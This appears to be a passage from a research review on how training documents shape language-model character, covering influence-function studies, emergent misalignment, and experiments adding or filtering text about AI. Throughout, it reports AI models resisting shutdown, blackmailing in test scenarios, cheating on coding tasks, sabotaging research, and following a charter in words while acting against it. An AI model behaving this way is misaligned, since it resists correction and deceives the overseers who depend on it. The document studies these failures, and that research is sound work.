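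Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model imitates examples in its training data and also learns from explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agent behave. They found no sentences in the data nearly identical to the model's output, so the imitation must be fairly abstract. Learning from descriptions matters for the difference between facts and dispositions because it means a document that states a claim can also affect how a model behaves. For example, an article warning that an AI would disable its off switch could make an assistant more likely to talk like such an AI. Documents about reward hacking had a similar effect in later experiments.

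The three replies support this to different degrees. In the paperclip conversation, the user asks the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent with a goal. An assistant that recites the scenario from articles has correctly answered a knowledge question. The reply about superintelligence answers "What are your goals?", which asks for a self-description. Only the shutdown conversation puts the assistant in a situation and shows what it does, and the top passages there were mainly stories. The evidence that descriptions shape what a model does is therefore weaker than the evidence that they shape what it says about AI.

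Grosse and colleagues also consider whether the assistant might have worked out that survival serves its goals. If so, one might expect passages about complex plans among the most influential, but there were none. They call this weak evidence against it, since an ability to plan could depend on many passages that each contribute too little to stand out. They prefer imitation as the simpler explanation. That seems reasonable for a few short replies from a 2023 model, but it has little bearing on current agents, which carry out long plans.

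Crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment judged most of the top passages relevant to the replies, which is some evidence that the rankings can be trusted. But the researchers had set aside passages whose influence came from only a few words, because these often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether such passages were errors or real influences. Among language models, they checked the accuracy of the scores only on the 810-million-parameter model, whose top passages shared little more than words with the replies.

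The scores also come from pretrained models, all of them smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that gave the replies. Grosse and colleagues therefore say their results explain why a reply was in the model's "initial repertoire", not why the assistant chose it. A reply in which the assistant agrees to be switched off must have been in the repertoire too. Scoring that reply would show whether the story about Hal raises the probability of refusal specifically or of any conversation about switching off a machine.

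Later work makes the influence of human stories more plausible. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and found that the characters' traits and behaviour can carry over to the assistant. The story of the man in the desert could have a similar effect, although fine-tuning on a set of chosen stories is far more concentrated than pretraining, where such stories are scattered among trillions of words.

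Anthropic has since made a similar claim about its commercial models. Euronews (2026) reports that the company now believes Claude's blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic also found that fictional stories about admirable AIs improve Claude's behaviour in tests that don't resemble the stories. This finding makes the explanation more credible but doesn't establish it, because good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. To test the claim directly, a developer would have to remove the text portraying AI as evil from the corpus and train the model again.

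### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, began with a model's internal features instead of its replies. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned matching copies on good advice. The harmful advice caused emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, in 17% to 35% of answers. For every feature i in a sparse autoencoder, they then computed

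Δᵢ = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy.

Both copies had learned about the same subject, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to medicine or law. The researchers picked about 30 features per model from those that had shifted most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested a bad character, such as sarcasm, manipulation or a "jailbroken" assistant.

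Adding one of these features to the activations of a well-behaved copy made it misbehave in a fifth of cases. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, is normally active when users try to turn an assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning had. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. All the effective features were in the middle layers, where Grosse and colleagues also found the most abstract patterns of influence.

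To find text that might have produced these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. For some features, the top documents were about fictional villains and included fan pages. For others, they were accounts of coercion and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse. The top documents for sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone, and many were blogs and opinion pieces. A filter for harmful subjects would miss much of this material and would remove the testimony of people who had suffered abuse.

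This ranking identifies documents that activate a feature, which are not necessarily the ones that created it. A villain's monologue written after the model finished training could score just as high. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so the million documents come from an open corpus assembled for another model, OLMo 3. At best, the results identify a type of text rather than the specific documents that created the feature.

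#### Human text and model-written answers

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. For three of the features, they kept 1,000 high-scoring documents and had a model write a question that each document could answer. In one version, another model cleaned up the web text but kept its content and tone. In the other, the model used the document only as a starting point and wrote a new question and answer. The table gives the share of misaligned answers at the same learning rate, and the share of incoherent answers where the study reports it.

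| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 27.5% (7% incoherent) | 35.0% (5% incoherent) |
| Cleaned-up web documents | 2.3% (73% incoherent) | 4.6% (32% incoherent) |
| Model-written answers based on those documents | 6.3% (16% incoherent) | 10.4% (10% incoherent) |
| Model-written answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Training on the human-written text did not reliably produce misalignment, but training on the model-written answers produced a modest amount. The effect also carried across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8% misalignment after training on answers based on documents that had activated Gemma 3's villain feature.

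Vetter and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the content of the documents than to the format and phrasing. This holds for Gemma 3, where answers based on random documents produced about 4 of the 10 percentage points, but not for Gemma 2, where they produced nearly 4 of the 6. The counts are also small, since each test had 240 replies and 10.4% is 25 of them. Pooled over models and learning rates, though, the chosen documents raised the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

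The failure of the human text is harder to interpret. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, and 73% of the model's answers were nonsense, so only the other 27% could count. After gentler training on 500 documents, 96% of Gemma 3's answers were coherent and fewer than 1% were misaligned. This negative result is easier to interpret, but it followed very little training.

Both versions put a question before the text, so a question alone was not enough. The text may also need to read as an answer, or it may need some feature of the way models write. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written answers do this efficiently. This fits the earlier finding that bad advice in a prompt had much more effect when presented as the assistant's own words than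 as somebody's document.

Villains in pretraining data could still do harm. The fine-tuning trained a finished assistant to reproduce web pages, whereas pretraining builds the features that the model later uses to answer. If those features come from stories about villains, the stories could be necessary for emergent misalignment but not sufficient. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models, one with the stories and one without, and then fine-tune both on the same harmful advice.

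### Political stances and moral reasoning

Values can also be studied at the level of a whole corpus. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and had language models classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one, although 93% or more of the documents were neutral. For eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the researchers computed a stance for each dataset,

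stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed),

and compared it with the model's own stance, which they measured by asking it to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools.

A model's political leanings correlated with those of its training data at 0.88 on average. In OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 for the base model, and later stages of training barely raised it. This suggests that the base model's political leanings resemble those of its pretraining data before anyone tries to shape them.

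The correlation between the models' stances and those of their pretraining data does not establish that a particular corpus produced a particular model's views. The datasets' stances correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, more closely than the models' stances did with their data, so swapping the datasets between models would probably have given similar results. The correlation is also based on only eight issues, and for the Pythia model it was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association rather than a cause.

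Their classification also shows that a text that informs can closely resemble one that argues. They note that a description of a country's tax system needs only a slight change to become a text about the system's inefficiencies. The first version would count as neutral and the second as political, although nearly all the facts would be the same.

Another approach is to search the training data for exact matches to a model's moral reasoning. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model, Many Morals* for OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. Across more than 26,000 English responses to moral problems, only about 3% of the tokens belonged to a matching passage. The matches were mostly in the intermediate reasoning rather than the verdict, and the amount of overlap was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts.

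The result makes it unlikely that the model was repeating moral judgements it had memorised. But exact matching is poorly suited to finding what taught the model to judge, because a model can learn this from many differently worded documents that share no phrase to match. Farid and colleagues report that 96% of the documents retrieved for English came from pretraining, but pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text, so a search for common phrases would give a high figure wherever the model's morals came from.

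*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of seven base models and found that each had directions for all five moral concerns tested. Post-training changed these directions but did not create them. Some of the separation was slight, however, because the threshold was an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A model also needs to distinguish loyalty from fairness to follow a novel, so these directions may reflect an understanding of morality more than a commitment to any part of it.

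### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) makes the boldest claim about values. Volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare to articles about supermarkets, restaurant chains, politicians and similar subjects. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck claim in their subtitle that such advocacy "shapes LLM values". They disclose that they work for animal welfare research organisations and that one belongs to the group that made the edits.

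They ran three tests:

- **TrackStar**, which ranks texts by how well their gradients align with a query's, scored 36 of the added sections and 36 other sections from the same articles on Llama 3.1 8B. Added sections took 68% of the top five places for 80 queries about animal welfare, and 52% for 90 queries about other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket has. Chance is 50%.
- **MAGIC**, which traces influence back through a training run, covered the fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 added sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten most influential texts for the animal welfare queries were added sections. For the other queries, four to six of the ten were.
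- **Fine-tuning** one model on the added sections and another on the random pieces gave perplexities of 8.4 and 12.4 on animal welfare text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better, and the difference is 32%.

The results leave little doubt that the edits affect predictions about animal welfare much more than predictions about store numbers. The TrackStar comparison is careful because both kinds of section came from the same articles. The 32% improvement is less impressive, partly because it is measured against a comparison model that had become slightly worse. The edits lowered perplexity by 29% from the model's original 11.9, before any fine-tuning. The abstract describes the test text as held-out, but the description of the method mentions no separate test set. If the models were tested on the sections they were trained on, part of the improvement comes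 from memorization.

#### Facts about policies, or values?

The scores don't establish whether the edits shaped values. Typical queries, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" and "Supermarket E cage free eggs", were requests for information, which a model could answer accurately without valuing animal welfare. Most of the examples also have no answer attached, so the scores may partly measure how well the model predicts the wording of the question.

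The control queries don't help, because they change the topic and keep the type of question. A comparison between facts and values needs both to vary:

| Topic | Question about a fact | Situation that calls for a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | What has Supermarket E promised about cage-free eggs? | A caterer wants the cheapest eggs for 300 breakfasts and doesn't mention hens |
| Something else | How many stores does Supermarket E have? | A caterer wants the cheapest napkins for 300 breakfasts |

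Brazilek and colleagues tested the left-hand column. A researcher could test the upper right-hand cell by comparing two equally helpful replies, only one of which points out that the cheapest eggs come from caged hens. If the edits raised the probability of that reply without a similar effect on the napkins, they would have taught the model something closer to a value.

The ranking suggests that the edits mainly taught facts. The edits that ranked highest consistently across runs gave specific commitments, years and critics, such as a restaurant chain's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and an organisation's complaint that progress was slow. Brief statements of a politician's position ranked lowest, though they come closest to expressing a value. However, many of the queries were about companies, so the politicians' pages may have scored low partly because they covered a different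 topic.

Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction rather than what a chatbot says. They suggest comparing the edits with animal welfare text by other writers, to see whether the volunteers' framing matters or only the subject. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a neutral report on egg production would have done as well as the advocates' version.

The study also argues that the edits have already shaped frontier models, and that the larger training sets of those models would dilute the effect by a factor of only two to five. This estimate compares a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of a trillion, and allows for the extra weight and repetition that Wikipedia receives. But the edits made up half of the 236 texts in the MAGIC and fine-tuning experiments. In the 15-trillion-token corpus, they would make up about one token in 47 million, assuming that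 each of the 118 sections had 300 tokens and the model saw each one nine times. The study notes that other reporting on the same policies may add to the effect, but that part of the effect would not come from the volunteers' edits.

### Tone and prose style

Tone is harder to find by searching than a fact, because no particular word has to appear. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared the two by reversing the usual question. Instead of asking how a training passage affects an output, they trained the finished model a little on the output and measured how this affected its loss on each training passage. One copy takes ten steps of gradient descent, which make the output x̂ more likely, and another takes ten steps of gradient ascent, which make it less likely. The score of a passage x is the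 gap between the two copies:

score(x) = |L(x, θ after descent) − L(x, θ after ascent)|.

For a single small step of size α, this is approximately

2α |∇L(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂)|,

where F is an estimate of curvature built from squared gradients. Apart from the constant and the absolute value, that is the ordinary influence formula with F in place of the Hessian. The formula gives the same number when x and x̂ change places, which is why the reversal works. It avoids computing a gradient for every training passage, but it takes two passes over the whole corpus for each output.

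Berdoz and colleagues trained one small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, where the style is uniform and the facts vary, and another on 2 million tokens of old books from Project Gutenberg, where style varies widely. Each model generated text, and each attribution method selected the passages it ranked as most influential. The table shows how much one training step on those passages changed the probability of the text, in percent.

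| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top passage | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| TrackStar, without its query-specific correction | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 44 | 15 | 128 | 259 |
| Ascent and descent | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

For facts, a single passage that keyword search can find had the largest effect, and adding more passages weakened it. For the books, the new method's top 20 passages had nearly five times the effect of its top passage alone. Berdoz and colleagues infer that style comes from many passages, while a fact may come from one.

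The inference is plausible, and random passages show no such growth. But besides using a different kind of text, the book model had less than a hundredth as much training data as the Wikipedia model, and even a random passage changed its output by more than 40%, so the book and Wikipedia columns are not directly comparable. There is also some evidence from retraining, though only for four generated texts. When the researchers removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each text and retrained the book model, removing the new method's choices raised the loss more than removing any other method's.

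What counts as style here is also uncertain. In one example, the model continued a sentence from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and the passage the new method ranked highest came from the same novel. But both texts are first-person accounts of a battle, and the most influential words included "flag", "bullets" and several instances of "I". The match may reflect Roe's prose, the battle, or both. Comparing a passage by Roe about a dinner party with a battle scene by another novelist would help to separate the two explanations.

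An assistant's tone is even further from a novelist's prose. To trace warmth, a researcher could write pairs of replies that give the same advice, one warmly and one coolly, and look for pretraining passages that make one reply more likely relative to the other. The score would have to keep its sign, because with the absolute value that Berdoz and colleagues use, a condolence letter that makes the warm reply more likely could rank as high as a curt technical manual that makes it less likely.

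## Pretraining with documents about AI added or removed

Attribution scores only estimate what retraining would show. Tice and colleagues tested the effect of text about AI directly by pretraining four models. The training data differed mainly in how much of it discussed AI systems and how the systems it described behaved. These changes clearly affected how the models answered questions about an AI assistant's conduct. It is harder to tell whether the documents taught the models to behave differently or taught them how AI systems are usually described.

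### Four models and two sets of questions

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to delete documents about AI and replaced them with more text from the remaining documents. For the other two, they added to ordinary text synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents, written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries, made up about 1% of the tokens and explained why the AI avoided the other option.

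The keyword filter deleted any document that contained a general AI term such as "large language models", the name of an AI company, or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000. It also deleted documents in which a word like "robot" appeared with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and many of the most common triggers were technical terms such as "neural networks". The filtered model had therefore read little about AI of any kind, favourable or unfavourable.

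Each of the test's 4,174 questions put the model in the position of an AI choosing between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The researchers generated matching documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

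| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made little difference to the matching questions and none to the others.

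Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the first and third models were close to chance. Always picking the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so part of the drop from 45% to 9% could come from understanding this kind of question better. Better understanding cannot explain the whole drop, however, because it does not determine which option a model prefers. When the researchers added the misaligned documents only at the end of training, the rate rose to 74%, well above chance.

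### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same example conversations and preference training. With a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 28% for the filtered model and 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. On the held-out questions, the figures were 31%, 23% and 7%.

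These gaps contradict the prediction, derived from the superficial alignment hypothesis, that models with the same post-training will behave alike. They do not distinguish persona selection from direct shaping of values, because both predict that the effect of the pretraining documents would survive post-training that barely covered the behaviour tested. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. Without a system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents got slightly worse after post-training, going from 9% to 13%, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch.

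Other models reached similar scores without the added documents. With the same system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Both are more capable models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding the documents is only one way to get a low score on this test.

#### When the documents arrive

The researchers also trained versions with synthetic documents added only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. Both used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the version with documents added throughout. The table shows how often each model made misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

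| Documents and timing | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

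Documents added later in training changed base models' answers more. After post-training, aligned documents added at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well on this test as ten times as many added throughout. This is some evidence against Minder and colleagues' claim that values have to be present throughout pretraining, although their documents were meant to teach a much broader set of values.

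The strangest result came from the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, which ended up with a misalignment rate of 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as earlier work found for toxic text. But this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup to explain the drop. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the result could be due to chance.

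The same limitation applies to the loss of general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, compared with 45% for the model with aligned documents throughout and 47% for the two models that got them late. On easy science questions, the unfiltered model scored 85% and the model with aligned documents throughout scored 74%. A model trained on the same aligned documents and filtered text scored 84% on those questions but did much worse in mathematics. Since the losses were in different subjects for different models, some of them are probably noise.

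### Knowledge of AIs or a way of behaving

This test measures how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so a model could do well just by knowing how AIs are described. Suppose it has read 2,800 accounts of AIs that, like Marlin, accept being switched off. When a question says that the model is an AI facing replacement, it can pick the option to hand over calmly by recalling those accounts, just as it would recall that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Out-of-context learning, the mechanism that Tice and colleagues propose, can shape either what a model knows or how it acts.

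The held-out questions rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the model memorised an answer for each scenario, but it may still have learned a general rule about what AIs do in such texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, which cover similar risks in the same two-option format. A model that had learned "the AI in these stories defers to its developers" could apply that rule to both sets without having any tendency to defer in its own work.

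A check with the much stronger GPT-5.2 helps clarify what the test measures. With a system prompt asking it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. When the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose, the rate was 99%. GPT-5.2 could identify the misaligned option in both cases, so its score depended on whose choice it was giving. Researchers could run a similar comparison on the smaller models by asking each post-trained model what AI systems usually do in a situation and, separately, what it would do itself. If the added documents changed the first answer but not the second, they taught an expectation about other AIs.

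#### Personality tests and stories

The personality tests suggest that any change in character was narrow. Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 questions with four possible replies each. One question asks whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback. The aligned documents lowered the base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Post-training removed most of the differences. A model that had become generally more considerate should have changed more. The documents may still have taught the models a disposition that applies only to dilemmas about AI safety, which TRAIT doesn't cover.

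Experiments with fiction make the objection more plausible. Two collections of stories about admirable AI characters, one of which rewrote classic novels to include a friendly AI companion, worked much less well than documents based on the test scenarios. Many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and these stories usually took place in low-stakes settings, so a small model may have had trouble generalising from them. But the stories should also have done worse if the scenario documents helped mainly by containing the answers.

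In another experiment, the researchers trained the post-trained models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. This persistence is useful for developers to know about, but it doesn't show whether the models had learned facts or dispositions, because models also usually retain facts, such as the capital of Poland, when they are trained on more Python.

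### Tests in which the model writes or acts

Letting the model write freely or carry out a task is a better way to look for a disposition. Three groups did this in 2026 with larger models and different documents, and got conflicting results.

#### The OpenAI replication

OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, and another copy on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy received neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to solve problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effects.

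On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the first study. The two copies trained on documents differed clearly in only two of seven tests of chat replies. The copy with aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the copy with misaligned documents did better on questions that call for concern for people's long-term well-being. All three copies had about the same average score in tests where the model acts as an agent, including coding problems it could pass only by cheating.

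Both copies gave chat replies at least as good as those of the copy trained on neither set. If models simply imitated the AIs described in their training documents, the misaligned documents should have made the replies worse. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good conduct more easily from later training. This would also fit the puzzling improvement in the smaller model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining. It does not fit that study's base models, where it made a large difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

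#### Documents about Claude

Anthropic had more success in tests where the model acts. Its documents discussed Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and included fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them were aimed at the blackmail scenario. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behaviour. This is good evidence that documents can change conduct in a situation they don't describe.

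Anthropic compared its model with one that wasn't trained on the documents. Given OpenAI's results, it would also help to compare it with a model trained on equally long documents about badly behaved AIs. Without that control, some of the improvement could come from training on any documents about AI. Other differences between the two companies' experiments might also explain why their results disagree. Anthropic's documents described the particular assistant it was training and gave reasons for its conduct, and the later reinforcement learning encouraged the same conduct.

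Anthropic was concerned that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Its experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but more training on documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. Other results show that recall and behaviour can diverge. Reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers. Models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and some of that gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In tests of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

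#### A charter the model could recite and ignore

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge from behaviour most clearly. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work by rules that never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 example assignments in which the two motives led to the same choice.

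In later tests where the motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, the documents determined which motive the copies took from ambiguous examples. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell to 13% in the first copy, and profit-seeking fell to 46% in the second.

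In conversation, the first copy still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as much as before, even though its behaviour had reversed. Questions about the charter's contents, or about whether the model preferred rules to profit, would therefore not have revealed the change.

This reversal is roughly what the Bayesian version of persona selection predicts. Ambiguous examples don't change the odds between the two motives. Suppose each conflicting example is twice as likely to come from a profit-seeker as from a rule-follower. Ten would multiply the odds of a profit-seeker by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which cancels a prior of 1,000 to one in favour of the rule-follower. With 164 examples, the prior hardly matters. The calculation overstates the effect, since the model still followed the charter 13% of the time.

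Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples demonstrated five of them. For the other two, training on charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Some of the apparent learning from descriptions may therefore come from demonstrations in the documents.

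The effect also depended on the kind of post-training. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Most of this evidence comes from one invented task, usually with a single run per condition. Maximising profit is also a common motive in ordinary text, which may have made it easier to bring back than following the charter.

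### Removing facts compared with removing a disposition

Filtering has worked better for facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. The comparison with the AI filter is unusually close, because the models have the same size and design, and Tice and colleagues built their unfiltered model from the same baseline. The stricter biology filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the AI filter removed 9.3%.

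The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

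Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the filtered model still made many. This differs in principle from removing a technical fact, which leaves the model only able to guess at it. When a model that has read nothing about AI plays an assistant, it still has to behave in some way, so it falls back on the human characters in its data.

This may be why adding documents changed the assistant's answers more than removing them did. The base model's misalignment rate on matching questions was 4% with both changes, compared with 9% when aligned documents were added and nothing was removed. Most of the extra benefit from removing documents disappeared after post-training.

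Dispositions also seem easier to change afterwards. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four post-trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining condition consistently protected against it. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship.

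The difference makes sense given how much a model has to learn in each case. It must learn many separate details to regain a body of technical knowledge, but if it can already write replies that accept shutdown and replies that resist it, it only has to learn which kind to give. The experiments measured success in different ways, so their results don't show how much easier the second task is. Still, they suggest that filtering can leave a model durably ignorant of a subject, while a good disposition from pretraining remains vulnerable to later examples of bad conduct.

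### Biases that reach the assistant through its grader

Pretraining can also influence an assistant indirectly, through the model that scores its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on pairs of replies that people have compared, then use its scores to train the assistant. The reward model is meant to represent human preferences, but it usually starts as a language model, with everything that model learned in pretraining.

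In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama models. They used 54 questions, half about the best things and half about the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

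For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst things. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the group averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation. For the Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

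#### Tracing the bias to the base models

The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to these words before any reward training, and even in the versions that had been through pretraining only. To find the largest differences between two language models, Christian and colleagues computed a score for every possible one-word answer. If Gemma gives the answer probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the score is

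½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The first factor keeps answers that neither model would give from dominating the list. The second is positive when Llama favours the answer and negative when Gemma does. For the question about the greatest thing ever, a comparison of two small models ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,000 tokens and "Love" second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

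The existing reward models had been trained on different data, so the researchers also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly close the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another group, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000.

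#### Counting the same bias twice

This inheritance matters because reinforcement learning combines the assistant's starting probabilities with the reward model's scores. In the standard formulation, the probability of reply y to prompt x after training is

p_after(y | x) ∝ p_before(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. The odds between two replies are therefore their original odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. Suppose the starting model favours a warm reply over an ambitious one by two to one, and the reward model's own bias contributes a factor of 1.5. The assistant then favours the warm reply by three to one. If both models come from the same base model, the same pretraining data may have contributed to both numbers.

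When a base model ranks "Love" highly, it is predicting how people answer a question. In a reward model, the same preference affects how replies are scored, which can then shape an assistant's behaviour. Documents about human life in general could influence an assistant this way without mentioning one, so this route differs from learning from statements about AI. However, Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, and most of their evidence comes from single words. They also compared whole model families, which differ in much more than their documents. Finding the text behind the preference for love or freedom would require pretraining runs in which only that text changed.

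## Choosing pretraining documents for character

A developer can try to shape a model's character by removing, correcting, adding or rewording training documents. Researchers have tried this since at least 2023, when Korbak and colleagues trained models on text together with scores for how well it matched human preferences (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*). Such a model still learns from text that scores poorly, but a user can ask it for text that scores well. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with around 100 million parameters. Most of the later evidence comes from fine-tuning or midtraining, because few groups can afford to repeat pretraining.

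### Removing documents

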